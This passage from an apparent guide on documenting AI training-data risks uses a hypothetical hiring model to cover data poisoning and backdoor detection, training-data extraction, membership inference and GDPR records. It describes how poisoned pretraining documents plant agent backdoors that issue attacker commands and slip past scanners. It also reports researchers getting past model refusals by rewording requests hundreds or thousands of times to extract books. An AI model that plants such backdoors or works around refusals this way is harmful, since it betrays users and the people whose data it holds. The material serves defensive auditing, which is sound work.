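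The experiments are limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, 13 billion parameters is small for a leading model, and the pretraining backdoors did not survive the further training that the team tried. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data. The hiring company can use 250 as a planning figure, but it has no reason to think that a smaller number would be safe.

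### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent produces an attacker's command. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison, 0.1% of the pretraining text, consisted of ordinary-looking documents that described the attacker's command as routine whenever a certain kind of file path appeared. After three stages of further training on clean data, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts containing such a path. Smaller models were less vulnerable, with rates of 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest.

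That attack used far more than 250 documents. The team describes 2,500 documents as 0.0005% of its data, so 0.1% is about 500,000. In one set of runs with a rare string as the trigger, cutting the number of poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. Complex behaviour seems to require more poisoned documents, at least to work reliably.

An attack on fine-tuning seems to require fewer poisoned examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that an attack succeeded more than 90% of the time after 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%) were poisoned. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor made a model answer in German for someone named Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, the model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Nobody has published a figure for a model that ranks job applicants, but "a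 few hundred" is a reasonable assumption until the company runs its own test.

### Why the record needs counts

If 250 of the hiring company's 200,000 records were poisoned, the share would be:

250 / 200,000 = 0.125%

Suppose the company reports that it checked 99% of its training data. That leaves 2,000 records unchecked, eight times as many as the attacker needs to poison. If the dataset grew to 2 million records and the company still checked 99%, 20,000 would be unchecked, but the attacker would need to poison roughly the same number as before. The documented percentage would not show this increase in risk.

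Samples have a similar problem. If a reviewer reads *n* records chosen at random, the chance that none of the 250 is among them is about:

(1 − 0.00125)ⁿ

For 500 records, this is 53%, so the reviewer would more likely than not see nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to read about 2,400 records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned record, or about 24,000 if the dataset had 2 million records. The reviewer might still not recognise it, because a poisoned record may be a genuine CV with a dishonest rating.

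The entry should give the total number of records, how many were checked, how those were chosen, and the smallest number of poisoned records the check would probably have caught.

Counts also matter when a developer claims to have diluted the poison. NSA and its partners recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned samples, provided there are few of them, but the later experiments make this hard to rely on. In one series of runs in *Homeopathic Learning*, 500 poisoned examples lost their effect as clean data increased. With 1,500, the highest rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. Clean data can even help the attacker. One model never showed the behaviour when trained on 15,000 poisoned examples alone. If the hiring company buys more applications to dilute a suspected attack, it should record this as a measure only after testing that it worked.

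### Provenance logs

A provenance log records who supplied each piece of data, when it arrived and who has changed it since. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed log that people can add to but not edit. The company should verify the log before each training run and cancel the run if the check fails.

The log is useful once the company suspects that ratings are dishonest, though it can't be used to determine whether a rating is honest. If a recruiter reports a stolen account, the company can use the log to find every rating the account has submitted since the theft and every model version trained on those ratings. Running totals by account are also useful, because fifty harsh ratings in a month may look like the work of a strict recruiter, but at that rate the account will have contributed 250 after five months.

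The documentation should state how many records have a known source and how many do not, what the provenance log contains for each record, and who can write to the log. The log will not reveal that a trusted supplier unknowingly passed on poisoned data.

### Hashes fixed at collection

For web datasets, the curator can store a hash of each page when adding it to the list, and the download tool can discard pages that no longer match. This largely prevents attackers from poisoning the dataset by buying expired domains, but it also discards pages that their owners have legitimately updated.

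As with model files, a match does not show that the original was clean, which NCSC-NZ and its partners also point out. Ordinary web crawls can't be checked this way, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with.

The entry should give the date the data arrived and the date each hash was computed, because checking the hash can't reveal changes made between those dates. It should also state how many files failed the check and what the company did with them.

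### Filtering and deduplication

Filters and deduplication both work well against attackers who put in little effort. Filters look for records that differ from the rest, such as random text or an unusual pattern of ratings. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so an attacker can't fill the dataset with 250 copies of one poisoned CV.

The poison that Hu and colleagues made would be much harder to catch because they spread it over 10,000 technical topics and up to 50 document styles, leaving few copies to find and nothing that looked like an attack. They conclude that a filter would need to catch almost every poisoned record. A filter that stops 90% of them still lets 250 through if the attacker submits 2,500.

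Filtering can also harm applicants. A filter that removes statistical outliers may remove the records of people with foreign qualifications or long career breaks, and the model will then learn less about them. The hiring company should check whose records were removed before it counts a large number of removals as a success.

The common entry "We filtered the data" gives the reader almost nothing to judge. A better entry would include the filtering rules and their version, the number of records each rule removed, and the result of a planted test, in which staff add harmless fake poison to a copy of the data and count how much of it the filter finds.

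### Comparison with a clean model

Comparing a suspect model with a clean one can reveal general damage. The hiring company could train one version with November's feedback and another without it, then have both rank the same 1,000 applications. If nurses rank 200 places lower in the version trained with November's feedback, the company knows to investigate that feedback. It can then retrain without a particular account's ratings and compare the rankings again to narrow down the source.

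However, ordinary performance tests are poor at finding backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%, so a buyer comparing those scores would see no reason to suspect poisoning.

The comparison also depends on having a clean model and clean test data. If the poisoning began in March, April's model is a bad reference for May's. The hiring company has no clean version of the base model to compare against. The entry should identify the reference model, explain why the company trusts it, and give the size of the test set and the largest difference found.

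### Backdoor scanning

A scanner tries to find a hidden trigger without knowing what it is. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes one for open-weight models. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and the scanner can make a model reproduce some of them by prompting it with the formatting markers of its chat template. It then searches the output for phrases that act like triggers, drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and making its answers unusually predictable. Parts of a trigger often work as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

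Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, a range that includes the hiring company's base model. The scanner needs the model's weights, so an employer with only API access can't run it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It might catch a backdoor that always gives an applicant the top score, but one that raises scores slightly would be harder to find. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

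In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), another team tested how readily a backdoored model reveals its poisoning. They drew 512 short passages from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one passage related to the backdoor, though it stood out when they compared the model with a second one. The test covered one backdoor and used unprompted samples, so it doesn't measure how well Microsoft's full scanner performs.

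*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) gives detection rates for a different method, which audits models for poisoning of a particular task. Given the task to examine, the method detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models over three runs. Without being given the task, it identified the right one for 53 to 56 models. It did worst when the attacker had used the least poison, identifying the task in only 11 or 12 of 36 cases. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

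These rates show how little a clean result can prove. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 models have been poisoned, and that a scanner catches 51% of them and wrongly flags one clean model in 30:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| Clean | 330 | 9,570 | 9,900 |

The chance that a given model is poisoned is 1% before the scan and 49 in 9,619, or about 0.5%, after it passes. If the scanner flags the model, the chance rises to only about 13%, so the company would need to investigate further before accusing the base model's developer.

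A detector's published error rates may not apply to a different model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) first measured its detector's false-alarm rate on models trained with a single recipe. The detector later flagged two clean models because they had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of the adjustments made at each training step). A correction removed both false alarms.

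How well detectors work also depends on the type of backdoor. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the detectors eventually did well on a simple trigger phrase, but two performed little better than chance on a harder backdoor. One of the harder backdoors in that study responded to a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. A similar backdoor in the hiring model could respond to something in an applicant's career history, so a scanner would have no strange phrase to find.

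A scan can find a trigger that works without finding the one the attacker planted. The scan in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) mostly produced garbled strings that were unrelated to the original triggers but worked almost as well. If the hiring company found and blocked such a string, the attacker's phrase would still work.

An entry on a backdoor scan should name the tool, its version and settings, the date, and the hash of the scanned weights. It should also give the tool's published detection and false-alarm rates and the kinds of backdoor its developers tested it on. If the scan finds nothing, the entry should say "this scanner found no backdoor", because no current tool can establish that a model has none.

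### Retraining from a trusted checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. If poison entered in March, the company can go back to February's checkpoint, remove the bad ratings and retrain on the rest. This repairs the model even if no one has identified the trigger, provided the company removes all the poison. It doesn't remove poison that was already in February's checkpoint.

Some developers instead continue training the poisoned model on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. The results are mixed. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened slowly under clean training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that clean training on people's preferences switched off an earlier backdoor. But the attack in *Thought-Transfer* (2026) still worked after three more passes through clean data, and Hu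 and colleagues' backdoors survived an entire clean pipeline. A developer who relies on clean training should test the backdoor again afterwards, which is possible only if someone knows the trigger.

The documentation should give the checkpoint's date and hash, the reason for believing that it predates the poison, and the data used since. The company should also practise retraining from the checkpoint. If it has deleted the old feedback, it will have nothing to retrain on.

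### What the agencies advise

In their 2025 guidance, NSA and its partners call for verifying again whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. The hiring company would therefore need to run checks every month and hold feedback to the same security standard as the original applications.

The agencies also recommend asking the developer of a base model to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a developer who never looked for poisoned data can sign it honestly. The hiring company should ask what the developer looked for and how.

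The guidance also covers how to tell poisoning from drift, the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate. The agencies consider slow changes more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This is a sensible way to set alarms, but a patient attacker can avoid triggering them by submitting 50 bad ratings a month, so slow changes still need investigating.

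The March 2026 guidance is the closest to a successor to the 2025 guidance, but it supplements that guidance rather than replacing it, since Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes it as a revision and expansion of an earlier publication on supply chains. It gives buyers a question to ask suppliers about each risk. For data poisoning, the question is how suppliers make sure that nobody has maliciously tampered with their training data. Many suppliers will answer that they use trusted sources, so buyers should then ask how many records they checked. NCSC-NZ and its partners also advise users to assess security tools for themselves, because the tools' effectiveness can be hard to verify.

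### The entry for the hiring model

With invented figures, the company's entry on poisoning could read:

| Subject | What the company did and found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Signature valid, training data unknown (details in the opening entry) | Any poison from before signing; first backdoor scan due in January 2027 |
| Original applications | Recorded the source of 188,000 out of 200,000; hashed all files in June 2026 | 12,000 records of unknown origin; any change before June |
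| Filtering | Removed near-copies; found 41 of 50 planted test records | Missed 9 of the 50; real poison may be harder to find |
| Reading by hand | Read 2,400 random applications and found nothing suspicious; if 250 were poisoned, the sample had a 95% chance of including one | Poison that looks like an ordinary application |
| Monthly feedback | Logs the account and time of each of about 6,000 ratings; uses at most 100 per account each month; reviews 12-month totals | Slow poisoning, or several accounts working together |
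| Comparison before release | Ranks the same 1,000 applications with the new version and with the version from before any feedback | Triggers that do not appear in those applications |
| Recovery | Keeps the version from before any feedback, with its hash; retrained from it successfully in an October exercise | Poison in the base model or the original applications |

Below the table, the company should state what it could not rule out:

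> We have not yet scanned for backdoors. The base model may contain one, and so may our fine-tuned version. The model's training data includes ratings from two accounts stolen last year, and we have not measured their effect. A person controlling one recruiter's account could submit 250 dishonest ratings in three months without exceeding our limit. We do not know how many dishonest ratings would change the rankings.

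## Measuring and reporting how much training data a model gives away

The hiring company's risk register lists the extraction of an applicant's phone number as unlikely because 10,000 test queries produced no leaks. That result is weak evidence if the testers asked only general questions about recruitment. A data extraction test and a membership inference test are more informative.

### Why models memorise

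Training adjusts a language model's weights to raise the probability it assigns to each next token in the training text. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as the way a CV lists jobs with dates. Sometimes it also memorises a particular passage, which means its weights encode the passage and give that exact wording a much higher probability than general patterns can explain. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

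Repetition in the training data is a well-established cause of leakage. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), researchers gave a model called Comma the beginnings of 1,000 passages from its training data and checked whether it continued them correctly for 50 tokens. The model's answers were correct 0.9% of the time for passages that occurred once in the data and 48.5% of the time for those that occurred ten times or more. The latter group had only 26 passages but accounted for more than half of all the correct answers. Repetition mattered less for another model, OLMo 3, whose rate rose from 0.2% to 2.8%.

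*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that memorisation can increase with the number of parameters and the amount of training data, because larger models retain more detail.

Rare sequences are a third cause. A model can guess that "sincerely" will follow "Yours", but it can predict an applicant's phone number only if it has stored it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* that the training records easiest to identify tended to be longer and contain more unusual words. Records used late in training were also easier to identify, so the hiring company's newest feedback may be more exposed than its original applications.

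Developers can counteract these causes. The Apertus team trained its two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using Goldfish loss, which skips selected tokens so that the model never learns an unbroken passage. *Apertus* (2025) reports that even after 128 exposures to a text, the models' continuations overlapped with the original no more than unrelated texts would. However, this overlap was averaged over 500 tokens, so one leaked phone number would hardly change it.

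### Extraction from a prefix

Testers usually take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 (the prefix) and check whether it produces the other 50 (the suffix). Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and in its verbatim form every token must match. Testers normally use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The same prefix then always produces the same output, so they prompt the model only once per prefix.

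A single greedy attempt can miss text that a real user could obtain. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. The model got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right but ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding picked the wrong token and the rest of the output diverged from the training text. Many services pick tokens partly at random. Under one common random setting, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, or about one in six attempts.

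Their probabilistic version of the test therefore asks how likely a passage is to appear within *n* attempts. If *q* is the probability that one attempt produces the suffix, the probability of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Turning this around gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen probability *p*:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

For a passage with a probability of 0.001 per attempt, an even chance requires:

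ln(0.5) / ln(0.999) ≈ 693 attempts

A 95% chance requires about 3,000 queries. Testers who can read the model's token probabilities don't have to send them all. They can instead multiply the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, which takes one pass through the model. For example, if each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

This helps the hiring company address a gap in its risk register, because the employer in its threat model can send 50,000 queries and nobody has tested that many. By the same formula, a phone number has an even chance of appearing within 50,000 attempts if its probability per attempt is about 1 in 72,000. The company can calculate which of its 200,000 applications contain phone numbers above that probability for a given prefix, although an attacker might find a prefix that works better.

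Hayes and Swanberg's team set no standard values for *n* and *p*, because a risk acceptable for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for personal data. An attacker can also check a phone number by calling it, so one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones may be enough.

### Memorised or merely predictable

A match between a model's output and its training data doesn't prove that the model memorised the text. A model could complete "I look forward to hearing from" without having seen any particular applicant's letter. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running the same test on similar text that the model never saw.

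One test of OLMo 2 32B used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, which were false positives. About 24% of the apparent extraction was therefore just prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The longer suffix gave a lower extraction rate but much better evidence, because prediction accounted for only about 5% of the matches.

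In the probabilistic version, the unseen passages (the controls) also set the threshold. Suppose the hiring company scores 999 applications that it kept out of training, and will accept a false-positive rate of 1%. It uses the tenth-highest of those scores as the threshold and counts a training application as memorised only if it scores higher. The company would need more controls to guarantee a rate below 1 in 1,000.

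The company already holds back applications for testing, which makes this easier. But it must make sure that no CV appears in both groups. If someone applied forty times and one of those applications ended up among the controls, the model might have memorized the CV from the others, which would raise the threshold and hide real leaks.

A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. By Cooper and colleagues' standard, Llama 3.1 70B memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would very probably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage right at their threshold for memorisation would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. They would call text "extractable" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries. A record should report both percentages, because better decoding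 methods can make more of the memorised text extractable.

### Books recovered from models

Researchers first showed in 2021 that large language models reproduce training text word for word, according to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026). In 2023, another team used a simple repetitive prompt to extract training text from ChatGPT. The longest passage they extracted had slightly over 4,000 characters, roughly two pages. Researchers have since recovered whole books.

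Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that the model would complete the second half of each window from the first. They counted the second half as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. As a control, they ran the test on books published after training, where only copyright notices and popular quotations met this threshold.

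Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few famous ones. Suffixes that the model would generate with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those with a probability of at least 1% covered 91%. The model could reproduce almost the whole book from the first few words of the first chapter. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, coverage stayed below 0.4%.

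The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of sequences from the full collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. A similar average would be just as misleading for job applications. If the hiring model gave away 0.6% of the text in 200,000 applications, that could mean a few harmless phrases from each person or the complete applications of 1,200 people. The record should include the worst cases as well as the average.

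Commercial services add refusals and output filters, which open-weight models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such services in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage and then repeatedly asked for more. Two services refused at first, so the team varied the wording of the request at random until one version worked. These are the results for the same *Harry Potter* book:

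| Model | Share recovered | Response to the first request | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Refused; complied after 258 variations | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Complied | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Complied | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Refused; complied after 5,179 variations, then refused again after chapter one | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words in the right order. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. They warn against using the figures to rank the models, because the settings differed for each. They also chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised, and most of their runs recovered 10% or less.

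GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later answered the identical one, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model is safe. A chatbot could also pass the usual prefix test while still retaining memorised text, because chatbots tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it.

Fine-tuning may also make a model reproduce more of the text it has memorised. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that recall of *Gone Girl* rose more than fivefold in three fine-tuned models. The hiring company should therefore test the model it sells rather than rely on results for the base model.

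These percentages are a poor guide to what a hiring model would leak, because passages from famous books appear all over the web, while most CVs appear in a dataset only once or a few times.

### Testing for membership

Membership inference starts with a score for how well the model predicts a record. The score alone proves little, because any model will predict a generic CV well, even one that wasn't trained on it. The strongest attacks therefore use reference models. The tester trains many models the same way as the target, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target resembles.

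Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, turned this into the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. It calculates:

(likelihood of the target's score if the record was in training) / (likelihood of that score if it was not)

If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation, in which the attacker uses only models trained without the record and looks for scores that would be very unusual among them.

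Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people whose applications were in the training data (members) and 10,000 whose applications were not. The table compares a cautious attack with one that readily labels people as members.

| | Cautious attack | Indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (share of members it identifies) | 2% | 60% |
| False-positive rate (share of non-members it accuses) | 0.1% | 40% |
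| Correct accusations | 200 | 6,000 |
| False accusations | 10 | 4,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 51% | 60% |

The cautious attack's overall accuracy is barely better than chance, but when it identifies someone as being in the training data, it is right about 95% of the time, and it exposes 200 people. The indiscriminate attack has higher average accuracy, but two in five of its identifications are wrong. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

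The result also depends on how many members the attacker's list contains. If an employer ran the cautious attack on 10,000 non-members and only 100 members, it would make about 2 correct accusations and 10 false ones. The employer could then penalize employees who had not searched for a job.

Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like accuracy, it is an average over all members and non-members. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that neither accuracy nor AUC reflects how much a language model has memorised, and calls for a standard benchmark with several measures.

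### How well strong attacks work

Reference models take a lot of compute to train, so for years researchers tested large language models only with weaker attacks. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 for most attacks. When they trained the target model in the usual way, with one pass through the data, LiRA did better than random guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack.

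Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack more successful. Over ten passes, the attack's AUC against a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Companies often make several passes when they fine-tune, so the hiring company should not assume that results for single-pass training apply to its model.

The team also found that many verdicts on individual records could flip if it changed the random seed that set the order of the training data. A company that tests only one trained copy therefore can't promise a particular applicant that they are safe. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA marked most confidently as members, 713 really were, but extracting even the most exposed one would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore learn who was in the training data without learning what they wrote, so the documentation needs a result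 for each test.

Computing power is less of an obstacle for a company that only fine-tunes. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning 128 reference copies of the hiring model for one pass each would take about 0.2% of the computing power used to train the base model.

### Tests that measured the date

Many earlier studies reported much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8. They often used text from before a model's training cutoff as members and text from after it as non-members, so an attack could succeed by recognising the date. In the hiring company's case, anyone could tell without the model that a CV mentioning a job started in October 2026 can't have been in a dataset collected in June.

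*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested simple classifiers that try to tell training data from other data without querying the model. They should do no better than chance, but they outperformed the published attacks, partly because the two groups had different dates and were collected in slightly different ways. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked more recent benchmarks for text and images and found that most still had severe differences of this kind.

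*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can establish the false-positive rate of any attack, including future ones, without non-members drawn from the same source as the members. This is a serious objection to using such tests as evidence against a developer whose data is secret. The objection is weaker when developers test their own models, because they can randomly set aside records before training.

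Newer benchmarks use models with public training data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares data a model saw before a given point in training with data it was due to see afterwards, since both come from the same shuffled pool. This method wouldn't work for the hiring company's monthly feedback, which arrives in date order. *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026) matches members with non-members and covers later stages of training as well as the first. The best of 18 attacks reached an AUC of 0.68.

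By contrast, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, report an average of 0.873 for an attack that turns records into multiple-choice questions. They tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The attack may be better, but a reader who sees a figure this far above the controlled benchmarks should first ask how the testers chose their non-members. The hiring company can check its own test by training a simple classifier to tell members from non-members without access to the model. If the classifier succeeds, the company needs to choose its groups again.

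### What a result must state

A leakage figure is hard to interpret unless the record also gives:

- **Data tested.** How many records, how the testers chose them, how often each occurs in the training data, and which unseen records served as controls.
- **The attacker's access.** Whether the testers could see only the model's answers, its token probabilities or the weights themselves.
- **Number of attempts.** Both the total and the number per record. Comma gave a correct continuation in 2.15% of its answers. If the leaks had been spread evenly, ten attempts per passage would have exposed about 20% of the passages, but the real figure was 3.1%, because the same few leaked again and again. Ten thousand queries about 1,000 passages are much weaker evidence than 10,000 queries about different ones.
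- **Matching rule.** The length of the match and how many differences the testers allowed.
- **Safeguards.** Whether filters and refusals were on or off. Results with them on describe what a customer could obtain. Results with them off describe what a thief with the weights could obtain.
- **Uncertainty.** A range as well as a rate. For Comma's 2.15%, the 95% interval ran from 1.35% to 3.01%.

### What developers publish

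Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives one of the clearer published results. Google sampled training text from across its sources and ran the prefix test with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. It counted a continuation as an exact match if every token was right, and as an approximate match if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. The Gemma 3 models memorised much less than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. Approximate memorisation was roughly 24 times as common as exact memorisation, so a developer that reported only exact matches would have missed most of the memorised text.

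Google also scanned the memorised output for personal information and found none. The scanner uses broad criteria and tends to overcount, which makes the result more reassuring. But Google scanned only output that had already matched a long stretch of training text. The test would miss a real person's phone number in an otherwise new sentence. The report describes the sample only as "a large portion" of the training data, so readers can't work out how rare a leak the test could have detected.

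In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested the model of that name, which Google trained with differential privacy, on about a million training samples and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation. If the samples were chosen at random, VaultGemma's true memorisation rate for text of that kind is probably below 3 in a million.

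Some documents describe how a developer prepared its data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* mentions removing duplicates and using "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information. Both steps should lower the risk, but neither measures how much training data the finished model gives away. A buyer who finds only statements like these should ask for a test result with the six details above.

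### Planted records

The hiring company can't be sure where its model learned a real applicant's phone number, because the base model may have seen it on the web. Testers can avoid this problem by planting invented records, called canaries, in the training data and looking for them later.

Here, each canary would be a fake application with a phone number made of an unused area code and seven random digits. A blind guess at the digits would have a 1 in 10 million chance of being right. The company writes 2,000 canaries, picks half at random for training and keeps the rest as controls. Because the split is random, the two groups can't differ systematically in date or topic. The company can also measure the effect of repetition by planting some canaries several times.

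Fake applicants could distort the rankings of real ones, so the company should plant them in a test copy that it trains the same way as the product. The result then applies to the training method, not to the exact weights that customers use. Invented CVs may also be easier or harder to memorise than real ones.

### The entry for the hiring model

With invented figures, the entry on leakage could read:

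- Model tested: a copy of the November 2026 version, trained with 1,000 canaries; another 1,000 withheld as controls.
- Limit, set on 2 November before testing: no canary planted once may be recoverable.
- Access and safeguards: testers had the weights and token probabilities; output filter off.
- Prompt and matching rule: the whole application up to the phone number; all seven digits must match.
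- "Memorised": more probable than the tenth-highest control, for a false-positive rate of at most 1%.
- "Recoverable": memorised, and at least 95% likely to appear within 50,000 attempts.

| Times planted | Canaries | Memorised | Recoverable | 95% interval for the recoverable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9 | 0 | 0% to 0.5% |
| 5 | 100 | 12 | 3 | 1% to 9% |
| 20 | 100 | 61 | 34 | 25% to 44% |

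- Reading of the result: the model met the limit. The 9 memorised canaries in the first row are about what false positives alone would produce. At the top of the interval, however, some 900 of the 200,000 applications could still be recoverable.
- Repeated applications: the company removed near-copies before training but has not measured how many it missed. Applicants whose CVs remain many times are at much higher risk.
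- Test through the API, filter on: 10,000 queries, no phone numbers.
- Membership inference: using 64 reference copies, testers identified 31 of the 800 canaries planted once (3.9%) and wrongly accused 10 of the 1,000 controls (1%). They used token probabilities, which employers cannot see.
- Not tested: names, addresses and disclosed disabilities; the recruiters' feedback; the base model's original training data, which the company does not have.

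## Documenting personal data, differential privacy and claims of anonymity

The hiring company's testers, who had access to the weights, recovered 34 of the 100 invented phone numbers they had planted twenty times each. If someone can get real applicants' data out of a model, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the model as well as the dataset, and the company must keep records on both.

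### What the GDPR requires in writing

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The hiring company is the controller for training. When it ranks an employer's current applicants, it probably acts on the employer's behalf, so the record should describe the two uses separately.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) confirms that the duty to document covers training, even if the developer's aim is to make the data anonymous. These are the main documents:

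| Document | What it must contain | At the hiring company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis (Article 6) | The legal ground for using the data, and why it applies | Legitimate interest, with a written assessment |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | The planned use, why it is necessary, the risks to people and the measures against them | Almost certainly compulsory, because the model affects who gets a job |
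| Record of processing (Article 30) | Purposes, kinds of people and data, recipients, retention times, security measures | Separate lines for training, feedback and ranking |
| Notice to the people concerned (Articles 13 and 14) | Who uses their data, why, and what rights they have | A notice to past applicants, most of whom never dealt with the company |

A controller that relies on legitimate interest has to document that its interest is lawful, specific and real, that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and that people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. "Improving our AI" would be too vague. On necessity, the company should explain why it could not train on fewer applications or remove the contact details first. The third point is the hardest to show, because authorities consider what people could reasonably expect, and someone who applied to a bakery in 2022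 would be unlikely to expect their application to be used to train a commercial ranking model.

Disclosed disabilities need a separate entry because they are health data, a special category that the GDPR bans controllers from using unless an Article 9 exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

### Access and erasure once data has shaped the weights

People can ask a data controller for a copy of their data, ask it to erase the data, or object to how the data is used. The controller can search its dataset for a person's name, but not a model's 8 billion weights.

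France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts this. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, a summary of its position, reports that a developer cannot currently identify a person in a model's parameters without additional information. Tests and simulated attacks may still show whether the model has learned something about that person. An applicant who sends their old CV supplies the additional information. The company can then run its extraction test on the CV and record the result with the request.

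The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* adds that developers must inform people when a model may have memorised their data. The notice to applicants should therefore mention the weights as well as the database.

Erasing one person's data is easier for the hiring company than it might claim. A single high-end chip, running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take roughly seven hours to make one pass through all the applications. The hiring company therefore could not plausibly argue that retraining for one person is disproportionate, though a company that trained a base model from scratch could.

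The company's recovery version predates any recruiter feedback but was already trained on the original applications, so retraining from it would remove a recruiter's rating but not an applicant's CV. To erase a CV, the company must retrain from the base model and then replace the recovery version too.

### When a model counts as anonymous

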